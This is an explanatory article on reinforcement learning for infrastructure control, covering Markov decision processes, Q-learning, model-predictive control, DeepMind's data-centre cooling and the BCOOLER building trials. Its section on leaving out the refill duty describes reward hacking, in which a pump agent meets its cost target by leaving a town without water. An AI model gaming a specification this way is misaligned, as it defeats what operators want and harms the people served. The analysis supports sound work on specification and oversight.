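# Reinforcement learning and autonomous action in infrastructure

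## How an agent learns a sequence of decisions from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the *agent*, learns to make decisions by trying them out and receiving a score for the results. The agent acts on and observes an *environment*, such as a cooling plant, a highway, a simulated power grid or the command line of a computer. The score, called the *reward*, is a single number that arrives after each action. In supervised learning, a program imitates labelled examples of correct answers, whereas a reinforcement learning agent learns only from its rewards. Training shifts the agent's behaviour towards the actions that bring more reward in total.

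Engineers have used reinforcement learning agents to control cooling equipment and chemical processes, researchers have tried them on highways and in simulated electricity grids, and AI companies use the same kind of training for language models that operate computer systems. In all these settings, the agent makes a series of choices, and earlier choices affect later ones. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) treats the field as a framework for sequential decisions under uncertainty, whose consequences may be delayed.

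### Costs that arrive late

A decision problem is sequential when an action changes the situation for the next decision. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a fed-batch bioreactor, a vat in which cells grow while operators add nutrients. The feed rate in one hour affects that hour's yield, but also how the cells grow for the rest of the batch, and so the quality of the final product. An operator who considered only the current hour could therefore ruin the batch without noticing a problem.

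Many industrial decisions lack this structure. Bloor and colleagues point out that if a plant settles into a new state much faster than prices change, each new setting is a separate problem that ordinary optimisation can solve. The sequential treatment becomes necessary when the plant and the prices change at similar speeds, as when electricity prices change hourly and a tank takes hours to empty.

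Suppose a small water utility has such a tank, nearly empty, and a pump to fill it. Electricity is cheap this hour, so filling the tank now costs 1. The next hour is the peak, and if the tank is still empty then, the utility must fill it at a cost of 5. The agent can pump now or wait. Pumping now is the better choice, although waiting costs nothing in the present hour. The agent has to learn this from a cost that arrives an hour after it decides to wait.

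### The pump as a Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model for such problems is the *Markov decision process*, which has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward for each move, and a discount factor. For the pump, the states are "cheap hour, tank empty", "peak hour, tank empty" and "tank full", which ends the problem. The agent can pump or wait in the cheap hour, but can only pump in the peak hour. Each action leads to a certain next state, so the probabilities are all 1. The rewards are the costs with a minus sign: −1 for pumping in the cheap hour, 0 for waiting and −5 for pumping in the peak hour. Control engineers usually minimise the costs instead, which is equivalent.

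"Markov" means that the probability of what comes next depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. Whoever chooses the state description must include enough information to meet this condition. If the utility had recorded the hour but not the tank level, two situations with quite different futures would be recorded as the same state, and no agent could tell them apart.

Real plants meet the Markov condition only roughly. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) models the chilled-water plant of a large building as a Markov decision process. The state is a list of 50 sensor readings and equipment statuses, refreshed every five minutes. An action is a list of twelve values, made up of on/off commands and *setpoints*, which are target values, such as a water temperature, that lower-level equipment tries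 to hold. The reward is the negative of the energy the plant uses in those five minutes. Luo and colleagues note in a footnote that they call the readings a "state" although the system is not strictly Markov with respect to them. A common remedy, described in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), is to give the agent a window of recent observations and actions instead of only the latest readings.

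A *policy* is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. Policies can be random, in which case π(a | s) stands for the probability of action a in state s. What training tries to raise is the *return*, the sum of rewards from now on with later ones counted for less:

G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

Here γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step later is multiplied by 0.9, and a reward two steps later by 0.81. Discounting keeps the sum finite in a process that never ends, so a penalty of 1 at every step adds up to 10 instead of growing without limit.

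The discount factor, γ, can reverse a decision. Waiting at the pump brings a discounted cost of 5γ, so for any γ below 0.2, waiting is the better policy by the agent's own measure. Someone has to choose γ, and it is hard to explain to the people who run a plant. Luo and colleagues used a fixed look-ahead window instead, partly because facility managers found it easier to understand.

### The Bellman equation

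A *value function* is an estimate of the return to expect from a state, or from taking a particular action in a state. Write V(s) for the value of a state under a given policy. The equation that ties these values together carries the name of Richard Bellman, who introduced dynamic programming, the method of solving a long problem by breaking it into one-step pieces:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

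In words, a state is worth the reward on the next step plus the discounted worth of the state where the agent lands, averaged over the actions the policy might take and the states that might follow. For the best possible policy the average over actions gives way to a maximum. It is usual to write that version for state-action pairs, with the letter Q:

Q*(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′) ]

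In the pump example, the peak hour has only one action, worth −5. Waiting in the cheap hour is worth 0 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5. Pumping in the cheap hour is worth −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1, because a full tank brings no further cost. The agent should therefore pump, since −1 is larger than −4.5. It does not need to look ahead to choose, because the Q value of each action in the cheap hour already includes any later cost.

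The probabilities matter once something can go wrong. Suppose the pump trips one time in ten, after it has used its electricity, and leaves the tank empty for the peak. Pumping is then worth −1 plus a one-in-ten chance of the −4.5, or −1.45. Pumping is still the right choice, but by a smaller margin.

If the transition probabilities are known, a computer can find the values by starting from any guess and applying the equation repeatedly. Reiter and colleagues explain that this works because, for γ below 1, the operation is a contraction, meaning that each pass brings any two guesses closer together, and they converge on the true values. At γ = 0.9, the largest error shrinks by at least a tenth on each pass. The method is impractical when the transition probabilities are unknown or there are too many states to list. If each of the 50 readings in Luo and colleagues' plant took only ten different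 levels, there would be 10⁵⁰ states.

### Q-learning

Q-learning removes the need to know the probabilities. Christopher Watkins proposed it in 1989. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every pair of state and action, and after each step it corrects the estimate for the action it has just taken:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracketed term is the gap between what the agent has now seen (the reward, plus its own best estimate for the state where it landed) and what it had expected. The step size α sets how much of that gap to close. The update uses no transition probabilities, because the environment supplies the next state. *Learning to Play* (2026), a recent textbook, therefore classes Q-learning as "model-free". It is also "off-policy", meaning that it estimates the value of the best policy regardless of which policy is choosing the actions.

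The pump agent starts with every estimate at 0 and a step size of 0.5, and we assume for now that it already has the correct peak-hour cost. Each time it waits, its estimate for waiting moves halfway to −4.5, going from 0 to −2.25, then to −3.375, then to about −3.94. Each time it pumps, its estimate for pumping moves halfway to −1. After trying each action once, the agent correctly ranks pumping (−0.5) above waiting (−2.25), though neither estimate is accurate yet.

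Learning takes longer if the agent must also discover the peak-hour cost. The first time the agent waits, it receives a reward of 0 and reaches a state whose estimate is still 0, so the estimate for waiting stays at 0. The agent then incurs the peak-hour cost, which changes the estimate for the peak hour to −2.5. The estimate for waiting does not change until the second attempt.

| Number of tries | Pumping | Waiting, peak cost known | Waiting, peak cost learned on the way |
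|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −2.25 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.75 | −3.375 | −1.125 |
| 3 | −0.875 | −3.94 | −2.25 |
| 4 | −0.94 | −4.22 | −3.09 |
| True value | −1 | −4.5 | −4.5 |

Each run moves the effect of a late penalty back by one step in the agent's estimates. This delay hardly matters with two decisions, but if the penalty came twenty steps after the choice that caused it, the estimate for that choice would stay at 0 through twenty complete runs.

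Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1 under four conditions, most of which practical systems violate. The rewards must be bounded. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. The step sizes must shrink, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The estimates must be stored in a lookup table with a separate entry for each state-action pair. The constant step size of 0.5 fails the third condition. This does no harm here because nothing in the example is random, but if the peak price varied from day to day, the estimate would keep fluctuating around the correct value. A step size of 1/k on the kth try would let it settle. Watkins and Dayan conceded that requiring endless trials of every action may seem a strong condition, but replied that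 no method could guarantee the best policy with less under the random conditions of their theorem.

### Leaving out the duty to refill

So far the utility has had to fill the tank by the peak hour. Suppose the engineer leaves that requirement out of the problem, perhaps because no operator has ever let the tank run dry and nobody thought to make it a rule. At the peak hour, the agent can now fill the tank for −5 or leave it empty for 0. Leaving it empty is better, so the peak hour is worth 0 and waiting is worth 0.9 × 0 = 0. Pumping is still worth −1, so the agent never pumps and the town has no water.

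The agent's estimates are exactly right, and its policy is the best one for the problem as written. The fault is in the *specification*, which is the reward, constraints and limits through which people tell an agent what they want. Electricity cost was a stand-in for running a water supply well, and the agent lowered it in a way that defeats that purpose. This kind of failure is called reward hacking. The same reward had worked perfectly while the duty to refill was in place, so people could easily have concluded that it was a good reward.

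An obvious fix is to add a penalty, c, for an empty tank at the peak. The agent will pump in the cheap hour if 0.9c is greater than 1, so any c above about 1.11 seems to be enough. An engineer who tried c = 3 would see the tank full every day. But suppose the pump trips one night and the tank is empty at the peak hour. Filling it then would reduce the agent's reward by 5, while leaving it empty would reduce it by only 3, so the agent leaves it empty. To prevent this, the penalty needed to exceed 5, which normal operation would not have revealed.

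The alternative is to remove "leave it empty" from the list of actions, as the original duty did. This replaces a penalty with a constraint, and whether a constraint can be guaranteed depends on what it limits. Luo and colleagues could guarantee limits on the agent's own commands, but not on later sensor readings, because enforcing those limits relied on a prediction. They also found it very hard to elicit specific penalty values for breaches.

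### Exploration

In the example of the utility with a duty to refill, suppose a faulty log gives the agent a wrong initial estimate of −10 for pumping, while its estimate of −4.5 for waiting is correct. If the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, it will wait every day and lose 5 each time. Because it never pumps, it never gets the information that would correct the error.

*Exploration* means deliberately choosing actions that do not look best, in order to learn their effects. The simplest scheme, ε-greedy, takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, the agent pumps by chance on one day in twenty. The first such day raises the estimate for pumping from −10 to −5.5, and the second raises it to −3.25, which is higher than the other action's −4.5. From then on, pumping looks best, and the agent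 chooses it most of the time. Learning this takes about 40 days on average, a small loss compared with incurring a penalty of 5 forever.

The agent still picks at random some of the time, so it now waits by chance on one day in twenty and pays 4 more than it needed to. People usually reduce ε as training proceeds. Random exploration hardly matters in a computer game, where losing does no harm. In a plant, every exploratory action has real effects, and nobody would permit some of these actions even once.

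Rare failures are the hardest to learn about. If waiting is harmless on 999 nights in 1,000 and costs 5,000 on the remaining one, the average cost is still 5 a night, but an agent that waits for 500 nights has a 61 percent chance of never meeting the failure. Reiter and colleagues single out large but rare deviations as making values particularly difficult to estimate, and infrastructure has many costs of that kind.

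### Neural networks in place of tables

A table with 10⁵⁰ rows is too large to store, so modern systems replace it with a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers, or weights. The network can serve as a value function, which takes in the state and outputs an estimate for each action. In the deep Q-network, which Reiter and colleagues describe in detail, the agent stores its past steps in a memory and draws random batches from it. For each step drawn, it computes the Q-learning target, which is the reward plus the discounted best estimate for the next state, and adjusts the weights to shrink the squared gap between target and estimate. If the network being trained also supplied the targets, they would shift with every adjustment. Training is steadier if the targets come from a frozen copy of the network that is updated only occasionally.

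The network can also be the policy itself, in which case it takes in the state and outputs either an action or a probability for each possible action. Policy-gradient methods train such networks by raising the probability of actions that turned out well. Many current algorithms are "actor-critic" methods, which train one network to act and another to estimate values, and use the second to improve the first. A policy network suits plants whose actions are continuous quantities, such as a valve opening or a flow rate, because it can choose an action without comparing every possible one.

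Unlike a table, a network generalises. Experience at 18 degrees also changes the estimates at 19 degrees, because both depend on the same weights. But using a network loses the guarantee of convergence, because the proof by Watkins and Dayan covers a lookup table. They warned that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other representations. Reiter and colleagues write that policies can generalise beyond their training data to some extent, but that their behaviour there is hardly predictable. Practitioners therefore try to make the training cover whatever the agent will meet in use, which for a plant includes heatwaves and equipment faults as well as ordinary weeks.

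### Simulators, records and live systems

Training takes a great deal of experience, which usually comes from a simulator. It runs faster than real time, and the agent can flood the tank or burn out the pump without damaging real equipment. Reiter and colleagues note that many successful applications of "model-free" learning do use a model, since the agent trains inside one. They don't need to consult the model while the policy runs, so the simulator can be as slow and complicated as its builders like.

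An agent trained in a simulator may learn the simulator's errors along with the plant's behaviour. One precaution, domain randomisation, is to train the agent on a range of simulated plants in the hope that the range covers the real one. Another is to start training in the simulator and continue on the real plant. Bloor and colleagues describe work on bioprocesses in which an agent first trained at length on an approximate model and then continued on the process itself, adapting to the ways the process differed from the model.

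*Offline reinforcement learning* works from recorded data, so it can misjudge actions that the records don't contain. Suppose the utility's records come from a careful operator who filled the tank in the cheap hour every day. If we apply Q-learning to those records with all estimates starting at 0, the estimate for pumping correctly falls to −1, but the estimate for waiting stays at 0 because the operator never waited. The operator's consistently good choices thus lead the agent to conclude that waiting is best. On a live system, the agent would try waiting and correct the mistake within days, but it can't test actions in recorded data. Methods for offline learning therefore keep the agent close to actions in the records, or lower its estimates where data is sparse.

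Learning on the live system removes both problems, but the agent must again try actions that may turn out badly. It is also slow. At one decision every five minutes, Luo and colleagues collected about 10,000 examples a month, which is very few for machine learning. They combined the approaches by training the agent first on data from the plant's earlier control, then retraining it every day with the newest data included. They write that such an agent has to be conservative enough to do well after training on old records, but also somewhat exploratory, or the new data would contain little worth learning.

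### Fixed rules, PID and model-predictive control

Reinforcement learning competes with methods that engineers have used for decades and trust. The simplest is a set of fixed rules. The plants in Luo and colleagues' study normally ran on a program of such rules, based on experience and basic physics, that determined when to switch equipment on and which setpoints to give it. Rules are easy to read and check, but they become hard to write well when the best setting depends on many things at once, and they do not adjust when equipment ages or the load changes. For the pump, with its two hours and known prices, a single rule ("fill the tank in the cheap hour") is already optimal, so a learning agent would waste money.

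Below the rules sits the PID controller, whose name stands for proportional, integral and derivative. It measures the error e between a setpoint and the actual reading, and sets its output to

u = K₁ e + K₂ ∫ e dt + K₃ de/dt

so that it responds to the present error, to the error that has accumulated and to how quickly the error is changing. Engineers tune the three constants. *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) puts its share of control loops in the process industries at over 95 percent, and *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) explains its popularity by its simplicity, its interpretability and the well-established methods for tuning it. For holding one quantity at one target there is seldom a reason to use anything else. But a PID controller has no notion of price or of time to come. Told to keep the tank full, it would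 pump whenever the level fell, at the peak as readily as at night.

*Model-predictive control*, the most serious alternative to reinforcement learning, does look ahead. At every step, a computer uses a model of the plant to predict the effects of different action sequences from the current state, and searches for the lowest-cost sequence that satisfies the constraints. It applies only the first action, then observes the new state and plans again. In the pump example, it would find the right answer immediately if the plan extended to the peak. With a one-hour horizon and no estimate of later costs, it would compare a cost of 1 for pumping now with a cost of 0 for waiting, and would wait.

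The comparison by Reiter and colleagues shows that the two approaches have nearly opposite strengths. Model-predictive control has a well-developed theory of stability and builds constraints into the problem. If the goal changes, engineers edit the objective, whereas a learned policy may need retraining. The weakness of model-predictive control is its model, which somebody must build, keep accurate and express in a form that an optimiser can handle. It also does its heavy computation when each decision is made, and for nonlinear problems there is often no firm limit on how long that takes. A trained neural network produces a decision almost at once because its heavy computation was done beforehand.

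Direct comparisons mostly favour planning where a good model exists. In the studies that Reiter and colleagues collected, model-predictive control beat reinforcement learning on cost by less than 4 percent for a power system and a thermal energy system, and by 16 percent for building temperature control. Reinforcement learning did better in studies with poor models, but those results deserve some caution because the planners did not use existing robust techniques for coping with a poor model. Reinforcement learning also outperformed planning in real-world drone racing.

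Reinforcement learning is preferable when consequences are delayed, a usable model would take too much work to build or maintain, and there is either a fast simulator or a large supply of data. Luo and colleagues chose it for the first two reasons. An accurate physical model of each building takes substantial effort, which is hard to justify for an older building. Where engineers have a good model and hard limits, they have little to gain by giving up the planner.

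In practice, industrial plants rarely rely on a single control method. A planner or a set of rules in the upper layer picks the setpoints, and PID controllers in the lower layer hold them from second to second. A learning agent usually works in the upper layer and leaves the lower one unchanged. Bloor and colleagues describe one design in which an agent sets an economic schedule and a model-predictive controller carries it out within the constraints, and others in which the agent only tunes a PID controller. They observe that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself provide the stability guarantees that industry expects, so the older methods stay in place to supply them.

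### Advice, approval and direct control

How much an agent is allowed to do is a separate question from how well it has learned. Under *advice*, the least autonomous arrangement, the agent displays a suggestion, such as "fill the tank now: expected cost 1, against 4.5 for waiting", and an operator decides what to do and does it. Under *action after approval*, the agent prepares the command, and the equipment carries it out once a person consents. Under *direct control*, the agent's actions take effect without a person approving each one. If the operator leaves the room, advice has no effect on the plant, a command awaiting approval is not carried out, and a plant under direct control continues to follow the agent.

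The field's terms can hide whether an agent advises or controls. Luo and colleagues' agent controlled the plant directly, although they write that it provided "recommendations". They had modified the building's management system so that it could switch between its normal controller and the agent. When the agent was in use, the plant acted on its recommendations automatically, though software checks could alter an unsafe command before it reached the equipment.

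A person could hardly have approved every action there. At one decision every five minutes, they would have had 288 a day to review, each with up to twelve values to check. Human approval suits slow, important decisions, such as shutting a production line for maintenance, but it becomes a formality when decisions come faster than a person can think about them.

Whether the agent advises operators or controls the system directly also affects what it can learn. If operators reject every suggestion to wait, the records contain no examples of waiting, and an agent trained on them can't learn what waiting leads to, just as it couldn't from a careful operator's records. Direct control produces the data that training needs, but it also lets the agent's mistakes affect the real system.

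People who give an agent direct control normally keep an *override*, the ability to take control back. An override is less useful when the cost of a decision arrives later. If a badly trained pump agent doesn't pump during the cheap hour, the operator sees an idle pump, a cost of 0 and no alarm. By the time the cost of 5 appears on the screen, the hour when an override would have saved money is over.

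## Cooling data centres and large buildings

In 2016, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had a system that advised data centre operators on cooling. By 2018, a new version controlled the equipment directly, and DeepMind later adapted the method to ordinary large buildings in the trials by Luo and colleagues. Google published little about the data centres, but there is a detailed record of the building trials, including the engineers' attempts to find out what the people running the plant wanted.

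### Advice in 2016

Servers give off heat, and the pumps, chillers and cooling towers that remove it use a good deal of electricity. The usual measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A building with no overhead would have a PUE of 1.

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes training an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks that learn the same task separately, on old readings from thousands of sensors to predict average future power usage effectiveness (PUE). Two more ensembles predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could reject recommendations that looked efficient but would push the building outside its limits. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out.

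This was hardly reinforcement learning in the strict sense. The networks learned to predict from records by supervised learning, and a search over possible settings used those predictions to choose among them. Evans and Gao call it machine learning throughout.

They give the saving in cooling energy as "up to 40 percent" in one place and as a consistent 40 percent in another. They equate it with a 15 percent cut in the PUE overhead, so cooling must have made up a little over a third of that overhead. If the PUE had been 1.12, for instance, that cut would have lowered the building's total electricity use by 1.6 percent.

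The published evidence was a graph of one "typical day" at one live data centre. PUE drops when the recommendations are switched on and jumps back up when they are switched off. The contrast is real, but a single day can't show how the system coped with other weather or other loads, and readers couldn't tell how typical the day was. Evans and Gao promised a publication on the method. Two years later, much of Google's data remained unpublished, according to *DCIM and DeepMind Take 2* (2018) in the trade magazine Electronics Cooling.

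*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) reports that the 40 percent claim was criticized for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. It attributes the criticism to *Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control* (Lazic and Boutilier, 2018), a paper about another Google system. That system controlled temperature and airflow on a server floor. It learned a model of the floor from a few hours of exploration on the live equipment, used the model to plan, and ran the floor more efficiently than the existing PID controllers. Jadhav and Liu put its cost reduction at 17.9 percent and call the result rigorously documented.

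### Direct control in 2018

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators had learned some useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but found that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. The operators prompted the move to autonomous control by asking whether they could have the savings without the manual work.

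The new version took a snapshot of the sensors every five minutes and sent it to neural networks in the cloud, which predicted how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use. The system picked the combination with the lowest predicted use among those that satisfied its safety constraints, and sent it to the data centre, where the local control system checked the actions before carrying them out.

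Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. The system estimated its uncertainty about each possible action and discarded those in which it had low confidence before making a choice. Verification had two layers: the system checked its choice against constraints written by the operators, and the local control system then checked it again against its own list. The cloud software and the physical plant stayed in constant communication. Continuous monitoring detected breaches of the safety constraints, and a breach triggered automatic failover to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to avoid sudden changes in equipment settings. The plant's ordinary rules served as a backup. A human could override any action by the AI at any time.

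Several of these mechanisms check the plant against a written list of limits, so they can't catch harms the list doesn't cover. To guard against those, Google relied on the uncertainty estimate, which removes unfamiliar actions regardless of their effects, and on operators noticing that something was wrong. Google also restricted the system to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result.

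Gamble and Gao report that AI control reduced the energy used per unit of cooling by 12 percent at launch and about 30 percent nine months later, compared with the plant's performance before AI control. They attribute the growth in savings to more data. Over the period of their graph, the number of training examples rose from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. But the comparison also includes savings from anything else that improved in the meantime, and Gamble and Gao do not separate these from the agent's effect.

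This version can more reasonably be called reinforcement learning, because the system kept learning from data that its own actions produced. Gamble and Gao do not use the term, but Luo and colleagues, who explain their own reinforcement learning algorithm in full, describe it as similar to the one in Google's data centres.

### How BCOOLER chose an action

Luo and colleagues' agent, BCOOLER, chose twelve settings for a chilled-water plant every five minutes. Each time, it had about a minute to choose them using 50 new readings. Its reward was the negative of energy use.

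BCOOLER started by generating possible actions. Even a coarse grid, with four values for each continuous setting, gives about 10 million combinations. BCOOLER built each combination one setting at a time and dropped options as soon as they broke a constraint on its commands, which left about 100,000 candidates. Most were close to the current settings, to allow fine adjustments, and a few were further away.

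An ensemble of ten networks then predicted the plant's average power use over the next fifteen minutes for each candidate. It also predicted the highest or lowest value that each of 24 other readings would reach. These readings, such as water temperatures, had to stay within limits.

BCOOLER allowed for disagreement among its ten networks by making its forecasts more pessimistic. Suppose the supply water must not exceed 45°F (about 7°C), and the networks predict an average of 44.5°F for a candidate action. The agent adds the standard deviation of their predictions to that average. If the standard deviation is 0.3°F, the forecast becomes 44.8°F and the agent keeps the candidate, but if it is 0.8°F, the forecast becomes 45.3°F and the agent rejects it.

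The agent ranked the remaining candidates with the same caution, adding the standard deviation to the predicted power use and choosing the lowest total. Given one action with a predicted power use of 400 kilowatts and a standard deviation of 5, and another with 390 and 20, it would choose the first, because 405 is less than 410. On one decision in twenty, or about 14 times a day, it explored by subtracting the standard deviation instead, so the two actions scored 395 and 370. It then chose at random, with lower scores more likely to be picked. Exploration favoured actions that might turn out well, but only among those that had already passed the filter.

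BCOOLER retrained its networks daily to estimate what followed each action under whatever control was then in use. Choosing the action with the best estimate gives a better policy, that policy produces new data, and the next day's estimates describe the improved policy. This alternation is called policy iteration, and BCOOLER carried it out on a working plant. Luo and colleagues avoided Q-learning, whose training target assumes the best action at every later step, partly because it is unreliable on recorded data and partly because finding the best later action would have meant repeating the large search throughout training.

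The agent looked only fifteen minutes, or three decisions, ahead. That was too short for deciding how many chillers to run, because a chiller was not supposed to switch on and off more than once in two hours, so the team wrote rules for that decision by hand. They left out the order in which chillers take turns, which could change only every few weeks. The learned policy therefore did not cover the decisions with the most delayed consequences, for which the sequential method should be most useful.

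### When the records contain only one way of running the plant

The team had no accurate simulator, so BCOOLER began with offline reinforcement learning on less than a year of records from the plant's old controller. That controller followed fixed rules and had kept many settings the same throughout. The networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and the building's load, and ignored the actions. Their average error was still low because the recorded actions hardly varied, but the networks were useless for choosing actions.

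Luo and colleagues found this out by testing the networks on questions with known answers. Engineers know, for example, that running two chillers at low load uses more energy than running one. The team took a moment from the records, changed the number of chillers from two to one, and checked whether the predicted energy use fell. In early versions, the prediction did not change. The team built a large set of such tests and made the combined score the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

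The team made two changes that helped. It cut the inputs from 176 available measurements to 50 and used different subsets of them for different predictions. It also stopped training on the old controller's records and used only the data that BCOOLER had generated. There was only about a tenth as much of this data, but it was more useful because it covered more varied actions.

### Alternating days

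Luo and colleagues tested BCOOLER for three months at each of two cooling plants. One served several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

The team alternated daily between the agent and the old rules. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on every day of the week over a two-week period. The team discarded data from the first two hours after each switch, when the previous controller still affected the plant. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, and averaged the differences. This design provides much stronger evidence than a comparison with the previous year's energy bills.

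BCOOLER saved about 9 percent of the plant's energy at one site and 13 percent at the other. Sensor readings went outside their limits about as often as under the old rules. Those rules were a fairly strong baseline, because engineers had tuned them while preparing the buildings for the trial. Part of the saving came from running the cooling towers harder to produce colder water. This used some extra energy in the towers but saved more than that in the chillers.

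Savings over a full year could differ from those in the trials, which took place between the cooler and warmer seasons. Luo and colleagues think the range of weather gives some confidence that the results will generalise. But their breakdown shows smaller savings when it was hot and the load was high, which is when a plant uses the most energy. The savings probably shrank because equipment near full capacity leaves fewer choices. The team also fixed software and adjusted constraints during the trials, so the figures measure the combined effect of the agent and the engineers looking after it.

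### Constraints that managers could recognise but not list

Those adjustments took considerable time. The managers of the two facilities could tell at once when something was wrong, but they had never had to write down every such judgement beforehand as inequalities that a computer could apply. After long discussions with them and with Trane, which supplied the building management system, the team arrived at 59 constraints on the agent's commands and 24 on the sensor readings. Some were intricate. One temperature limit depended on six other quantities, some measured and some chosen by the manager, which could change over time.

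The finished list was often too strict. On some steps, the constraints conflicted and the filters removed every candidate action. Control then returned to the old rules while the engineers worked out which constraints were incompatible. The team found less obvious errors by comparing the two controllers' decisions. The list unintentionally prohibited some actions that the old rules took routinely and that BCOOLER would also have taken. In a few cases, the limits were so tight that both controllers kept breaking them.

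A constraint also applies to a sensor reading, which may not match the quantity it is meant to control. In one case, the main supply sensor had a limit of 45°F, and a chiller's own sensor read two degrees higher than the main one. BCOOLER learned to set that chiller to 47°F, which brought the main reading to exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as a success, since setting the chiller to 45°F would have overcooled the water. If the main sensor had been the faulty one, the same behaviour would have delivered water that was too warm, and a check based on that sensor would not have detected the problem.

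The managers accepted small violations of the limits on readings, so the team could in principle have added a penalty for each degree and minute over a limit and let the agent balance it against energy use. But suitable penalty values were no easier to obtain than the limits had been. The team instead used the filter, which respects the limits if the predictions are correct, and corrected it by hand when it went wrong.

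### Whether one number can express a goal

Managers who can't put a price on a violation may have a trade-off in mind that they can't state, or what they want may not be a trade-off. The difference matters because reinforcement learning depends on the idea that a single number can represent a goal.

In 2004, Richard Sutton stated the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that anything we mean by a goal can be treated as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. In "Reward is enough" (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further and proposed that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They maintained that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and that methods that keep objectives separate solve special cases. "Scalar reward is not enough" (2021),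 a reply from researchers who work on those methods, disputes that the single-number approach is the more general one.

The mathematics partly supports the critics. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, review proofs that a list of several rewards can express strictly more than a single reward, and that a problem with constraints can't in general be turned into one without them. They then ask exactly which goals a single reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. A reward reproduces those preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

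- *Completeness:* the person can compare any two prospects, even if only to call them equal.
- *Transitivity:* the preferences do not go round in a circle.
- *Independence:* if A is better than B, then an even chance of A or C is better than an even chance of B or C, and likewise for any other odds.
- *Continuity:* if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
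- *Temporal indifference:* putting the same step in front of two histories may shrink the difference between them, by a factor that depends only on that step, but never reverses it.

When all five hold, the worth U of a history that starts with step t and continues with h is

U(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) U(h)

which is the familiar return, except that the discount factor may vary from step to step.

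Ordinary operating limits can break these conditions. Suppose a manager wants the lowest energy use, provided that the expected number of overly warm hours is at most one a day. Plan A uses 100 units of energy and has one warm hour. Plan B uses 80 and has two, so it is not allowed, and A is better. Plan C uses 130 and has none. Now toss a coin between each of the first two plans and C:

| Prospect | Expected energy | Expected warm hours | Allowed? |
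|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | yes |
| B | 80 | 2 | no |
| A or C, by coin toss | 115 | 0.5 | yes |
| B or C, by coin toss | 105 | 1 | yes |

Both coin tosses are allowed and the one with B uses less energy, so the preference has reversed and independence fails. No penalty per warm hour can reproduce these preferences. A avoids one warm hour by using 20 more units of energy, so preferring A to B requires a penalty above 20, but preferring the coin toss with B requires a penalty below 20. By the theorem, a more elaborate reward would also fail.

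An absolute limit violates continuity. If a manager would refuse any chance of overheating, no matter how large the saving, then no finite penalty is large enough to represent that preference, because the saving will outweigh the expected penalty whenever the chance of overheating is small enough.

Some goals also depend on what the plant did earlier. A manager might want two chillers to share the work, one in the morning and the other in the afternoon, in either order. Let m₁ and m₂ be the rewards for running chiller 1 or 2 in the morning, and a₁ and a₂ the rewards for the afternoon. To favour sharing, m₁ + a₂ and m₂ + a₁ would each have to be larger than both m₁ + a₁ and m₂ + a₂. This is impossible, because the first two sums add up to the same total as the last two. If the afternoon state records which chiller ran in the morning, however, the agent can receive a reward for switching. Bowling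 and colleagues discuss an abstract version of this case and note the same solution. For a plant that balances its chillers over several weeks, the state would have to include weeks of running hours.

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that a goal which breaks the conditions is poorly considered. This is a fair objection to the coin-toss manager, who accepts a two-hour breach as long as enough cool days might have happened instead. It is less convincing when the condition a goal breaks is completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single reward rules out goals whose parts can't be compared or measured on a common scale, and recommends being open to other ways of describing what an agent should do.

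The BCOOLER trials do not refute the hypothesis. The managers tolerated small violations, so they probably did have some rate of exchange between comfort and energy. A suitable reward may well have existed, but that was little help to the engineers. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient procedure for building the reward from a person's preferences, but someone must first answer questions like "what chance of an hour's overheating would you accept for a guaranteed 5 percent saving?" These questions ask a manager who can't name a penalty for the same information in another form. BCOOLER used a single number for energy and 83 separate limits, and people could find and change a limit that turned out to be wrong.

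### Later systems in working data centres

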